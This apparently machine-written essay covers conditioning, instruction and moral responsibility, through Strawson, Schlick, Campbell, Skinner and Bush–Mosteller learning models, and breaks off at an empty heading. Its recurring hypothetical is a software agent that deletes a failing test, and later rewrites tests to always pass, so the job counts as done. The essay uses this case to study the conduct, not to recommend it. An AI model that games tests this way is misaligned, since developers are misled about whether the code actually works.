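# Conditioning, instruction, and which learners can be held to account

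## Two ways of correcting a learner

People correct learners in two broad ways. Conditioning attaches rewards or penalties to what the learner does, or pairs one stimulus with another, until the behaviour changes. Instruction helps the learner understand what to do, or why. The distinction belongs partly to the psychology of learning and partly to moral philosophy, where it bears on whom we may hold responsible for what they do. A penalty can work on a creature that has no idea what the penalty is for, but blame seems to require more, and many philosophers conclude that it fits only those who can respond to reasons. Others disagree, and the dispute matters in practice to anyone deciding how to treat an animal, a small child or a computer program that has done something it should not have.

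This section uses three invented cases. In the first, a dog takes its master's chops off the kitchen counter. In the second, a four-year-old girl eats the slice of cake that her mother had kept for her brother. In the third, a software agent, which is a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, has to repair some code. The job counts as done when the code passes every test, and each test is a short program that checks whether the code does what it should. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes it, the remaining tests pass, and the job counts as done.

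The dog, the girl and the agent will each stop if corrected properly. The master can shout whenever the dog goes near the counter. The mother can withhold dessert for a week, or ask the girl how she would feel if her brother ate hers. The developers can train the agent further, with a penalty for every deleted test. Suppose all of this works and none of the three does it again. The master may still say that the dog was to blame for the chops, the brother will certainly say that his sister was to blame, and an irritated developer may say the same of the agent. These are claims about the offender rather than proposals for correcting it, and they could be false however well the correction worked.

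### Conditioning, instruction and reasons

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conditioning, which the ethicist Garthoff describes for general readers in *Training an animal?* (2024). In classical conditioning, a learner comes to respond to one stimulus because that stimulus has repeatedly accompanied another. Ivan Pavlov rang a bell whenever he presented food, until his dogs salivated at the bell alone. Operant conditioning, which Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner popularised, changes how often a learner does something by following it with rewards or penalties. A dog that gets a treat for sitting on command sits more readily the next time, and a cat whose owner sprays it with water whenever it nibbles a houseplant learns to leave the plant alone.

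Psychologists use the word "punishment" differently from everyone else. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) defines it as a procedure in which an unpleasant stimulus depends on the learner's having made a certain response. Shouting at the dog meets that definition, and so does lowering the program's score, if a lower score can be unpleasant to a program at all. In the ordinary sense, punishing someone also means trying to convey that they did wrong and deserve the treatment. Garthoff argues that operant conditioning lacks this element, which he calls responsibility.

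Instruction teaches through the learner's understanding of what to do or why. The mother who asks her daughter how she would feel is instructing her. The week without dessert is, by itself, conditioning, though a bright four-year-old may draw a lesson from it that nobody explained.

Instruction of this kind often gives the learner a reason, a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something. The fact that the cake is her brother's is a reason for the girl to leave it alone. Philosophers distinguish reasons in this sense, which justify, from reasons that merely explain. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, illustrates the difference with the question "Why are you so short?", which is at most a request for an explanation, because it makes no sense to ask people to justify their height.

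Someone can do what there is good reason to do without doing it for that reason. After enough shouting, the dog walks past the chops, and there is an excellent reason for it to do so, because they are someone else's dinner. But if the dog stays away only because the counter now frightens it, that reason plays no part in its behavior, and it will also stay away from its own bowl if the bowl is on the counter. The girl who leaves the cake because it is her brother's stops holding back once he says she can have it, because her restraint depended on the cake being his.

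The frightened dog may still act for a reason. It may expect a shout and want to avoid one, but that is not the consideration that made taking the chops an offence. On Smith's account, a person can act for reasons she never consciously reflected on and does not even remember, but it must be reasonable to expect her to defend them, which would be hard to expect of a dog.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

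In its thinnest sense, being "responsible" for something means only having caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a wrecked harbour and a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase. The dog, the girl and the software agent are all responsible in this sense. Even a competent adult can be causally responsible for something without being morally responsible for it. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but she may well not be blameworthy for it.

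Philosophers distinguish up to three kinds of responsibility beyond causal responsibility. Gary Watson began the division in 1996 by separating attributability from accountability. Shoemaker (2011), the paper Smith was replying to, added answerability between them.

An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses what the agent cares about or stands for. Psychopathic cruelty is the standard hard case. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, reports Shoemaker's view that we may fittingly disdain psychopaths for their cruelty because it really is theirs, even though they have great trouble recognising the force of moral considerations. On the same view, animals and very young children may lack a character in the relevant sense, so the theft of the chops might not be attributable to the dog even in this way.

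Answerability concerns judgement. An agent is answerable for something when it makes sense to ask her to justify it and to assess the reasons she gives. In Shoemaker's example, as Smith retells it, Martha hints every year about the anniversary present she would like, and every year her husband George misses the hints and buys carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is disappointed in him and could sensibly ask him what he was thinking, but she feels no resentment and wants no penalty.

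Accountability adds demands and sanctions. In a second story, Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. He has violated a demand that the relationship depends on. Holding him to account means requiring him to answer for that, with blame or some other sanction if his answer fails. As Levy summarizes Watson's view in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, someone is accountable for an action if others can fairly sanction them for it.

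Smith thinks the whole division is a mistake and that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She has a strong objection to the two stories about George. Suppose one year Martha loses patience and tells him, with plain resentment, that she does not like carnations. George is the same man and has done the same thing, so her reaction can hardly have changed the kind of responsibility he has. Smith argues that the difference between the carnations and the affairs is how serious the failure is.

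She seems right about George, who is a competent adult in both stories. Better evidence for separate kinds of responsibility comes from agents who have only one of the relevant capacities, whom Shoemaker discusses in his later book. According to Talbert, the book holds that answerability requires the ability to compare the reasons for and against acting, while accountability requires empathy, the ability to take up another person's point of view or feel what that person feels. Shoemaker suggests that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are poor at the first and quite capable of the second, so it may be inappropriate to criticise their moral judgement but not to ask them to feel what they have done. A four-year-old could be in a similar position, hopeless at weighing her appetite against her brother's claim but able to see, when he cries, what she did to him. It is therefore safer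 to assess each kind of responsibility separately in an unfamiliar learner. If Smith is right, the learner will have both or neither, and assessing them separately will have taken only a little extra effort.

### Resentment, management and two sorts of plea

The modern discussion of what it is to hold someone responsible begins with *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson starts from how much people care about the attitudes others show towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will resent him only for the contempt.

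Strawson counts resentment among the reactive attitudes, along with gratitude, forgiveness, indignation and guilt. All of them rest on an expectation that others will show a reasonable degree of goodwill. To resent someone is to treat that person as a participant in a relationship who has failed to meet this expectation. Indignation is resentment on somebody else's behalf, and guilt is what people feel when they hold themselves to the same expectation.

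Strawson contrasts these with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Someone who takes it can fight or negotiate with the other person, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Someone who only conditions a learner is taking the objective attitude to it, even if they do so with affection.

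A learner who responds to training may still be an appropriate target of resentment. Strawson points out that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults as a matter of policy, out of curiosity, or for a rest from the strain of being involved with them. An employer who designs a bonus scheme does something similar. Taking this attitude towards people does not show what they are capable of.

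Strawson also sorted the things people say to ward off resentment into two groups, a distinction that later discussions rely on heavily. "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realised" and "He was pushed" concern a single act. They deny only that this injury showed ill will, and leave the agent's standing intact. "He's only a child" and pleas of serious mental disorder concern the agent, and invite us to suspend the reactive attitudes towards him altogether, or at least for a time. Watson later named the two groups excuses and exemptions, and those names are still used.

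The cake example shows the difference between an excuse and an exemption. If the girl thought the slice was hers, she has an excuse, and offering it on her behalf presupposes that she might otherwise have owed her brother an apology. If her mother says "She's only four", that is an exemption, and it would hold even if the girl knew whose cake it was. People can easily slide from one plea to the other when they talk about the software agent. "Nobody told it that the tests had to stay" is an excuse, while "It's only a program" is an exemption. Someone who offers the excuse has granted, perhaps without noticing, that the program is the kind of thing that could need one.

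Exemption can be partial. Strawson treats the upbringing of young children as a borderline case in which parents can take neither attitude in a pure form, because the child is still developing the full range of human attitudes. Their treatment of her changes as she develops, and scolding her is partly a rehearsal for holding her responsible. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) compares children with dogs. We may reprimand either for fighting in a park without holding them morally responsible, but children need to be drawn into the practice of holding one another accountable because they will normally grow up into it, and dogs will not. Delon adds that in both cases the parents may be blameworthy for what happened, even though the learner is exempt.

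### Fitting blame and useful blame

Scolding the dog may be useful even if the dog doesn't deserve it. People usually mark this distinction by asking whether an attitude is fitting or only useful.

An attitude is fitting when it represents its object correctly. Fear represents something as dangerous, so fear of a harmless animal is not fitting, even if it happens to keep someone out of trouble. Several philosophers treat resentment the same way, but they disagree about what it represents. According to the survey by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen holds that resentment includes the thought that the other person showed an objectionable pattern of concern and deserves to suffer for it, while Jada Strabbing holds that it includes the thought that the person could have acted with a better will. If resentment represents only ill will, more offenders are fitting targets than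 if it also represents an ability to have done better.

Some philosophers have defended usefulness as the basis of responsibility. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where reward and punishment should be applied so that they work. Read strictly, this makes the dog responsible if shouting at it works, and the software agent responsible if a penalty changes its output, though almost nobody would call either correction blame. Strawson accepted that blame and punishment help to regulate behaviour, and that people may have good reason to change these practices if they turn out not to. But he denied that this effect is even the right sort of basis for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a harsher objection, that in exceptional cases a concern for good results could give us reason to treat people as blameworthy when we know they are innocent.

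Blame can also be correct when it cannot improve the person blamed. Nobody can improve Nero by blaming him for the burning of Rome, but if he did it, the blame is not mistaken. Talbert makes the same point about anger towards the dead.

Strawson dismissed appeals to an intuition of fittingness as "a pitiful intellectualist trinket". He thought that the reactive attitudes as a whole neither need nor allow a justification from outside. But he saw plenty of room for criticism and justification within that framework, so someone can ask whether blame fits a dog or a program without asking for a justification of the whole. Manuel Vargas makes a more careful case for usefulness than Schlick's. He defends the whole system of praise and blame on the ground that it cultivates the capacities that responsible agents need. That would give the mother a reason to scold her daughter a little before the girl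 strictly deserves it. It would give the master the same reason only if scolding could cultivate those capacities in a dog.

Anyone who has to judge a particular learner, animal or artificial, can take the questions in this order:

1. What did the training change, and did it achieve what it aimed at?
2. Did the learner understand anything, or did its behaviour simply shift?
3. What test would tell those two apart?
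4. If the learner does respond to reasons, is blame a fitting response to what it did?
5. Does the way it came to be as it is alter that answer?

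## What conditioning does and when it has succeeded

Edward Thorndike ran the first careful experiments on how rewards change behaviour. He shut cats in puzzle boxes, which they could open from inside by a simple action such as pulling a rope tied to the door, and timed their escapes. The times fell only gradually, as the course text *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning* describes. Early in training, a cat that had just escaped by pulling the rope might well try something else first the next time. After about twenty trials, it would pull the rope as soon as it was inside. Thorndike attributed the learning to trial and error rather than insight, because a cat that understood how the rope worked would have been unlikely to try something else first.

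Thorndike drew the law of effect from such results and set it out in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Roughly, the law says that when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, any response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation. The animal is then more likely to repeat that response when the situation recurs. If discomfort closely follows a response, the connection weakens. More satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

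Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by what the animal does, although the word suggests a feeling. A satisfying state is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. An observer can check this without a theory of what cats experience.

Conditioning becomes less effective as the delay between an act and its consequence grows. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn to escape from the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the fourth. Similarly, an electric shock ten or twenty seconds after a wrong move has little or no effect on that move. Under the law of effect alone, then, shouting at a dog an hour after it took food from a plate would not teach it to stop taking food.

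Thorndike thought that this law, together with a law about repetition, accounted for all learning, including human reasoning. On his view, a child learns to speak largely because people reward the bits of babble that resemble words. That was too ambitious, and he later gave up most of the half of the law that dealt with discomfort. But the original law describes the mechanism in its simplest form. As Hearst explains it, Thorndike's animals automatically came to "feel like" making a certain response in a certain place, without coming to expect anything. It is hard to keep expectations out of the account. A textbook from Washington State University credits Thorndike with the law but says that we repeat a response because we expect the same result. Conditioned animals may act on expectations, and some experiments are designed to find out, but the law does not require it.

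### Reinforcement, punishment, shaping and extinction

B. F. Skinner adopted the law of effect and removed its remaining psychological vocabulary. He used "operant" for behaviour that acts on the environment and has consequences. According to Macmillan's *Operant Conditioning*, he avoided the word "voluntary" because it would have implied a conscious choice or intention. In his terms, a reinforcer is any event that makes the response before it more likely, and a punisher is any event that makes it less likely.

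Reinforcement and punishment can each be positive or negative. "Positive" here means that something appears after the response and "negative" that something goes away, so negative reinforcement is not a kind of punishment, though people often use the phrase that way.

| | Something appears | Something goes away |
|---|---|---|
| The response becomes more frequent | Positive reinforcement: a dog gets a treat for sitting | Negative reinforcement: a rider slackens the rein when the horse turns |
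| The response becomes less frequent | Positive punishment: an owner sprays a cat that nibbles a plant | Negative punishment: a mother withholds dessert after the theft of a cake |

A trainer can only reinforce what the learner already does. For more elaborate behavior, trainers use shaping, which means rewarding rough approximations first and then only closer ones. To teach a pigeon to turn in a full circle, a trainer might feed it for any movement to the left, then only for a quarter turn, then only for a half turn, and so on, without the pigeon ever needing to know that the goal is a full circle.

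Extinction is the gradual fading of a behaviour once reinforcement stops. Unlike punishment, it adds no new consequence to the behaviour. If a dog visits the counter for meat, its owner can extinguish the visits by never leaving meat there again, or try to punish them by shouting.

Skinner also offered a theory of why punishment works, in a passage from *The Behavior of Organisms at Fifty* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces. When an animal is shocked after pressing a lever, classical conditioning links the lever to the animal's emotional reaction to the shock. Approaching the lever then brings on that reaction, so the animal presses less. Any action that eases the unpleasant state is also strengthened and competes with pressing. In the dog's case, approaching the counter has become unpleasant and walking away brings relief, which explains its behavior without reference to who owned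 the chops.

### The arithmetic of reward

In the early 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller put this kind of learning into mathematical form. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, describe a learner by the probabilities of its possible responses, and treat each kind of event as a fixed operation on those probabilities. In a simple case, a reward changes the probability *p* of the response just made to

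*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

The 0.2 is a learning rate, which an experimenter would have to estimate for a real learner. Suppose a dog sits on command one time in ten, so *p* = 0.10. The first rewarded sit raises the probability to 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.28. The second raises it to 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.424, and the third to 0.424 + 0.2 × 0.576, or about 0.539.

Each reward raises the probability by one fifth of the difference between its current value and 1, so the gains shrink as the dog improves, from 0.18 to 0.144 to about 0.115. After *n* rewards the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ, which passes 0.90 at the tenth reward and never reaches 1. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* describes the new probability as a weighted average, with four fifths of the weight on the old probability and one fifth on certainty.

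A penalty can similarly reduce the current probability by a fifth. Three penalties would lower the dog's probability of sitting from 0.539 to 0.431, 0.345 and then 0.276, which is still higher than before training. Shaping is necessary when the dog rarely or never sits on command, because the trainer can't reward a sit until one happens. The average wait for the first sit is ten commands at *p* = 0.10 and a thousand at *p* = 0.001, and if *p* is zero the dog never sits.

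The rule calculates the new probability from the current probability, the response, and the event that followed it. It has no term for the learner's understanding of why the reward came, so it predicts the same future for two dogs with the same probability of sitting, however they got there. It has no term for fault either. A penalty multiplies *p* by 0.8 whether the response was a theft or a sneeze, and whether or not the learner deserved it. Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, was happy to think of a learner's constants in this kind of model as physical properties, like an object's mass or hardness. He hoped that researchers might one day estimate them for a rat and a man as reliably as they can weigh both on the same scales.

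Later versions are less simple. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024), which models people contributing to a common pot, the size and direction of each step depend on how far the player's payoff is above or below a fixed aspiration level. The same payoff can therefore encourage one player and discourage another. This is closer to human disappointment, but the aspiration is only a number that the program subtracts from the payoff.

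How well a learner fits the rule is not evidence of whether it understands what it is doing. Bush and Mosteller applied their model to dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant and rats running a simple maze, and also to people learning words and people choosing between two options. The people presumably had some idea of what they were doing. A model can predict how often someone will do something without describing what that person thinks about it.

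### When conditioning has succeeded

People use the word "conditioning" both for what a trainer does and for the result. Gilbert Ryle drew the relevant distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Task verbs, such as "treat", "hunt" and "run", describe an activity. Achievement verbs, such as "cure", "find" and "win", report that something further has come about. A doctor can treat a patient impeccably without curing him, because a cure also requires that the patient get well. This further requirement is the activity's success condition, meaning what must happen for the activity to achieve its aim.

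Psychologists have had a similar argument about the word "punishment". Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto distinguish two sorts of definition. Procedural definitions, such as Skinner's from 1953, cover only what the experimenter does. Church's definition is procedural too, since it requires only that an unpleasant stimulus depend on a response. Functional definitions also require that the response become less frequent, and the best-known is Nathan Azrin and William Holz's from 1966. "Punish" is therefore a task verb for Church and an achievement verb for Azrin and Holz. If the master shouts every time and the dog goes on stealing, he has punished it by Church's definition but not by Azrin and Holz's.

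The second usage, which defines a punisher by its effect, has with good reason become the more common one in experimental psychology. Some dogs enjoy being shouted at, or at least prefer it to being ignored, so a researcher who counted every shout as a punishment would misclassify some of them. But if a punisher is whatever reduces behaviour, then "punishment reduces behaviour" can never be false. As the course text on operant conditioning explains, Skinner made the claim testable again by requiring that a reinforcer or punisher identified by its effect on one response also work on others. If spraying the cat stops it from nibbling the plant, spraying should also stop it from scratching the sofa.

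A fall in frequency is still not enough for success, because something else may have caused it. The dog may have toothache, or the master may have started eating fish. In *What is learning?*, De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors define learning as a change in behaviour that results from regularities in the learner's environment. They illustrate this causal requirement with the grip reflex of newborn babies, which disappears with age. The baby has learned something if the reflex disappears because people have repeatedly touched the baby's palm, but not if it disappears only because the brain has matured. To find out, one would have to vary the touching and hold everything else constant. In operant conditioning, the regularity that matters is the relation between a response and what follows it, so conditioning has succeeded when that relation has changed how often the learner makes the response.

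A learner can meet this standard without becoming any better. De Houwer and colleagues point out that a change brought about by regularities need not improve how the learner gets on with its environment. A dog that is now terrified of the whole kitchen has been successfully conditioned. If the software agent stops deleting tests and starts rewriting them so that they always pass, the penalty has also succeeded, because it has reduced deletions, even though the developers wanted something the penalty didn't measure.

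The definition also leaves open what goes on inside the learner. De Houwer and colleagues recount that for decades many psychologists took classical conditioning to be the unconscious linking of a stimulus with a response. Research in the 1960s and 1970s then found very little sign of conditioning in people who were unaware of how the events were related, and in 1974 William Brewer concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans. Many psychologists lost interest in the subject. Yet the people in these experiments had changed their behaviour because of what the experimenters arranged. Only the theory of how this happened had failed. If awareness of the arrangement usually changes adults' behaviour, then conditioning can work through understanding as well as without it. Knowing that the training worked therefore gives us almost no evidence about whether the learner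 understood.

### Pigeons that earned nothing

In ordinary training, the behaviour produces the reward. A dog sits, and the trainer gives it a treat for sitting. Skinner removed this connection in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every fifteen seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

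Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, two or three times between meals. Another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been prominent before the feeding began.

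Skinner attributed these habits to coincidence. The bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does it more often. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit again. A short interval between feedings helps because the bird has less time to do something else. Once a habit was established, food could come much less often and still maintain it. One bird kept hopping from side to side for many hours on one meal a minute. When Skinner turned off the feeding clock, the bird hopped more than 10,000 more times before the habit had nearly died out. He turned the clock back on and the hopping returned. After he extinguished it a second time and restarted the clock, the bird began walking about the cage and never went back to hopping.

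The food had certainly changed the birds' behaviour, but nobody had set out to teach a pigeon to turn anticlockwise, so if conditioning had succeeded, it was not because a trainer had. Ryle allowed for achievements without a corresponding task, such as finding a coin without looking for one, and the turning pigeon would be a case of this. Skinner held that a reward need only follow a response to strengthen it, whether or not the response produced the reward. He admitted that his clock had not removed every regularity, since pigeons tend to do similar things fifteen seconds after eating. But that regularity was in the pigeons' habits, and the food would have come just as often if they had done nothing.

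Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) offered a different account in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, after repeating the procedure and recording what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. Early in the interval the birds did various things, but in the last seconds before food most of them came to peck, even if they had been doing something else at the early feedings. If coincidence had produced these habits, they should have differed from bird to bird, but most of the birds came to do what pigeons generally do with food. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) use the term stimulus substitution for the explanation that the bird responds to signs of approaching food, including the passing of time, much as it responds to food itself. If so, the pecking is more like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs than the sitting of a trained dog.

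The two accounts disagree about which regularity produced the birds' habits. Skinner thought it was the accidental succession of movement and food, which would make this operant conditioning, while Staddon and Simmelhag thought it was the regular return of the food, which would make it closer to classical conditioning. Skinner could point to the variety of his birds' habits and to the hopping bird that later took up walking. But the pecking in the later experiment is hard to explain his way, which is a reason to hesitate before citing his pigeons as a clear case of operant conditioning. On both accounts, regular feeding gave a bird a stable habit that did nothing to produce the food.

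Skinner compared his pigeons with card players who have rituals for changing their luck, and with bowlers who twist their arms after releasing the ball. In a later chapter on Skinner's research, Staddon objects that the comparison persuades by inviting readers to put themselves in the pigeon's place. This seems right, because a card player who taps the table three times usually has some belief, however half-hearted, about what tapping does, and one can ask him to defend it. Skinner wrote only that the bird behaves "as if" there were a causal relation, and his experiment gives no reason to think the bird believes there is one.

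### Schlick: the responsible are the correctable

By this standard, success depends on how often a learner does something and why that frequency changed. Moritz Schlick thought of responsibility in much the same way. He was a leading figure in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who regarded many traditional problems as confusions about language, and he thought free will was one of them. He makes his argument in *Problems of Ethics*, published in German in 1930, and *Free Will* (Bonicalzi 2024) presents it sympathetically.

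Schlick held that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward. He called punishment "an educative measure", meaning only that it shapes motives so that the offender does not repeat the act and others do not imitate it. On this view, the responsible person is the one whose motives must change to prevent the act from happening again. Schlick rejected the idea that punishment repays a wrong, because he thought it close to barbaric to suppose that more pain could make up for the pain already caused.

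Schlick's account of responsibility explains several ordinary judgements rather well. If a man hands over the cash box at gunpoint, we blame the gunman, and according to Schlick this is because it is the gunman's behaviour that we need to change. We do not punish people with severe mental disorders because promises and threats would have no effect on them. We do not pursue a great-grandparent who passed on a vicious temperament, because nobody could measure the contribution and the great-grandparent is out of reach. None of these judgements depends on whether human choices have causes. Schlick thought responsibility requires choices to have causes, because threats and promises could not affect a choice that nothing influenced.

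### Campbell's four cases

The example of the dog that stole the chops comes from C. A. Campbell, a Glasgow philosopher who defended free will in the traditional sense. In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, Campbell (1951) judges Schlick's view by Schlick's own standard, the ordinary use of the word "responsible". Punishing the dog may well improve its motives the next time it could steal food, so on Schlick's view we should hold it morally responsible, but we don't ordinarily do so.

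If Schlick replied that a dog's motives are not of the right sort, he would have to say what the right sort is, and that criterion would replace correctability in deciding who is responsible. For example, if the learner must be able to defend its motives, responsibility depends on the ability to give reasons rather than on whether punishment works.

Campbell's second case is a wrongdoer like Nero, who is dead and can't be punished but whom historians still blame. Bonicalzi finds this objection unpersuasive, because Schlick needs only the theoretical possibility of influencing the culprit's motives. Campbell foresaw that reply but thought Schlick could not accept it, since his theory held that responsibility matters to us as a means of controlling future conduct. Bonicalzi has the stronger argument on consistency, because Schlick can identify the person whose motives produced the act even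 when that person can't be influenced. But it remains unclear why anyone with Schlick's interests should care who that person was. The reply also doesn't address the case of the dog, which is alive and can be punished.

In the third case, someone has had a terrible upbringing. We tend to say that such a person is more to be pitied than blamed. On Schlick's view, an upbringing should reduce responsibility only if it makes the person harder to influence, and Campbell saw no reason to believe that it does. This is Campbell's weakest objection, because he offers no evidence for the psychological claim it depends on. A brutal childhood might well leave someone less responsive to threats. But suppose two offenders respond equally well to punishment, and only one had such a childhood. Many people would still blame that one less, and Schlick cannot explain why. Whether a learner's history should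 reduce blame is a separate question.

The last case is a sincere but muddle-headed man who sacrifices a great deal to do what he takes to be his duty, and endangers the public by doing it. Most of us would be willing to pressure him to stop, which is all Schlick means by punishment, but we would not think him wicked and might even admire him. This case is at least as damaging to Schlick's account as the case of the dog, because the man is a competent adult and nobody can object that he is the wrong kind of learner.

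### What the dog lacks

Campbell wrote that we excuse the dog for stealing because we suppose that it "couldn't help it" and that its theft was one more link in a chain of causes and effects. From this and similar judgements, he concluded that responsibility requires a power the dog lacks, which he called contra-causal freedom. This is the power to choose differently even if everything up to the moment of choice were exactly the same.

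Campbell supported this intuition with an argument. Blaming someone for not doing something implies that he ought to have done it, and "ought" implies "can". Philosophers such as G. E. Moore had suggested that "he could have done otherwise" often means only "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to", which is compatible with every choice having a cause. Campbell answered with the example of lying. Nobody doubts that a liar could have told the truth if he had chosen to, since he was able to speak. Yet we can still sensibly ask whether he could have done otherwise, so we must be asking whether he could have *chosen* otherwise.

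The four cases do not establish this diagnosis of the dog. The dog differs from its master in many ways besides any freedom from causes. It cannot say what it was doing, it does not know what property is, and nobody could explain to it why it should have left the chops alone. Any of these might be why we do not blame it. The sincere man also poses a problem for Campbell's diagnosis if it is meant as a full account of blame, because he presumably has all the freedom Campbell requires and we still do not blame him. He lacks ill will, which Strawson later made central to resentment.

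Freedom from causes would not by itself make a dog accountable, either. Imagine a dog whose behaviour really is a matter of chance, so that when the Bush–Mosteller rule gives a 0.539 probability of sitting, nothing determines whether the dog sits this time. It could have done otherwise with everything else the same, yet it is no easier to blame than an ordinary dog. Campbell would say that he meant a genuine choice, not a chance event. But then he needs an account of what makes something a choice, and that account may explain, without appealing to contra-causal freedom, why we exempt dogs from blame.

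Campbell also relied on what people ordinarily think, but Bonicalzi notes that later research has found that ordinary opinion supports him much less clearly than he supposed. This would not have troubled him greatly, because he thought that unreflective people overlook obstacles less tangible than a broken leg, and that a philosopher whose analysis agreed with theirs should be uneasy.

### Grading, giving up and keeping responsibility

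In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), J. J. C. Smart defended something close to Schlick's view. He distinguished two kinds of praise. People sometimes praise to grade qualities such as looks or speed, and the opposite of this is dispraise. They also praise to credit someone with responsibility, and the opposite of that is blame. Smart thought that blame, as usually practised, involves a confused belief in uncaused choices, and that a clear-headed person would keep the grading and drop the rest.

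Grading does not depend on uncaused choices, and it can also influence people, since most care about their grades. Smart's example is a schoolboy who has not done his homework. Threats are pointless if the boy is too stupid to do it but may work if he is lazy, and that is the only difference the teacher needs to know about.

Treating blame as a grade accounts for the dead wrongdoer, because we can grade the dead. The sincere man gets a high mark for courage and a low one for judgement. But we can also grade apples, which have nothing to answer for, and a low grade makes no demand on anyone. Smart could accept this, because he wanted to reform the practice of blame, not describe it. However, someone who asks whether the dog or the software agent is to blame for what it did already knows that it did badly, so a low grade doesn't answer the question. The dog is also in the same position as the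 lazy boy with respect to threats.

Skinner wanted to go further and give up the notion of responsibility altogether. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) he argued that people give credit and blame when they cannot see the causes of behaviour and withdraw them as the causes come to light, so advances in the science of behaviour will leave less and less to credit or blame anyone for. If delinquency comes from the delinquent's environment, he argued, we should change the environment, and trying to instil a sense of responsibility is a waste of effort. Like Skinner, Campbell thought that responsibility cannot survive if all behaviour has causes outside the person's control, but he kept responsibility and denied that all behaviour has such causes.

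John Staddon, the psychologist who had re-examined the superstitious pigeons, thought a behaviourist should reject the premise they shared. *On responsibility and punishment* (Staddon, 1995) defends responsibility by arguing that holding people responsible works only because their behaviour depends on its consequences. If it did not, laws and penalties would be pointless. The more consequences govern behaviour, the more sense it makes to tell people that they will have to answer for what they do. A society that stopped doing this because science had shown that behaviour has causes would be removing one of the causes of good behaviour.

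This is a good reply to Skinner, but it mostly repeats Schlick's theory, and a dog's behaviour also depends on its consequences. Staddon can still distinguish people from dogs in one way. Most people who obey a law have never been punished for breaking it. They heard about the penalty, understood that it applied to them, and avoided it. Schlick also relied on this when he said that punishment should discourage others. In the Bush–Mosteller rule, by contrast, a penalty lowers the probability of a response only after the learner has made it. A kitchen notice saying that thieves will go without supper might stop a visiting nephew from taking the chops, but it would not affect the dog.

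## What instruction adds

The nephew leaves the chops alone because he understands what the kitchen notice means for his supper. Instruction relies on such understanding. Philosophers have disagreed about how much of it a learner needs and how to tell whether a lesson has produced it.

### Garthoff's three kinds of learning

Garthoff divides learning into conditioning, instruction and education. Conditioning aims to change behaviour and requires only that the learner can associate one thing with another. Instruction requires understanding and aims to make the learner better at reasoning about what to do. Garthoff's examples are a dog learning to find its way round an agility course or get through a new pet door.

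Education requires critical thinking and a concept of oneself. Its aim is to enable people to explain the world, argue about the grounds for a decision, and ask whether their actions were justified. Garthoff sees no strong evidence that any other animal can do this. A mother who asks her daughter how she would feel if her brother ate her cake is already educating her, in Garthoff's sense, because the question invites the girl to judge her own conduct. If the mother only explained that the cake was for her brother, she would be instructing her daughter.

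The division comes from Garthoff (2019), who sorts animals by their mental capacities in *Animal Punishment and the Conditions of Responsibility* and asks, for each category, whether punishment can be appropriate and what form it may take. He wants to avoid using human punishment as the only model, which would lead us to think that all punishment requires a great deal of intellect, but he also wants to account for the human capacity for critical reasoning, without which we would miss what is distinctive about punishing people.

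Garthoff sees an important difference between instruction and conditioning in that an instructor addresses the learner. Cats and dogs don't know grammar, but they can understand what many words refer to, and their owners often listen to their noises and try to work out what the animals mean. Garthoff adds that an owner who rebukes a dog should consider how the dog has interpreted what happened. Conditioning requires none of this. An automatic sprayer could teach a cat to leave a houseplant alone as well as its owner could, and how the cat interpreted the spray would not matter.

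Talking to a learner isn't enough to make a lesson instruction. If Pavlov had said a word before feeding his dogs instead of ringing a bell, he would still have been conditioning them. Nor is talking always necessary, since people can pick up the rules of a game by watching others play. Addressing a learner makes sense only if the learner may understand, but doing so is weak evidence that the learner will. Garthoff's agility course raises the same problem. A trainer could use treats to shape a dog's behaviour one obstacle at a time, and a spectator might not be able to tell this from instruction.

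### Drill, training and the demand for reasons

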